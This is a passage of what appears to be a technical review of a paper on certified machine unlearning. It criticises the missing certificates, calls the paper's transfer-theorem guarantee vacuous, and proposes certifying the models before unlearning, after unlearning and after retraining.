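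The other three tests require actual values, and the paper reports no computed certificate for any unlearned model. The main text and appendices give accuracies, membership results and recovery curves, and the appendices also restate the theorem and discuss what it might mean for unlearning. Without a certified score and the σ and η used to compute it, readers can't tell whether the bound is below the score before unlearning, is close to the retrained score, or covers a useful distance.

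The claim is weakest in the list of contributions, where they say they have established non-vacuous guarantees for certified unlearning. These guarantees rely on the transfer theorem, which holds only with probability at least zero for an ordinary network with 11 million weights. That excludes nothing, so the guarantee is vacuous here even by the minimal standard.

Zhang and colleagues' reading of a smaller bound as a sign of deeper forgetting also needs the two controls.

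Certifying the existing networks could fill much of this gap. Wang and colleagues certified a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in about one GPU-hour, so certifying the dog classifier before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining would take a few hours. With 1,000 noisy copies, a certificate at the radius of 0.4 used in the recovery experiments would need such strong noise that the lower bound on the retained classes would probably be too low to be informative. Testing a smaller σ would show how far from the unlearned weights the bound stays informative, and might produce a certificate that passes both controls.
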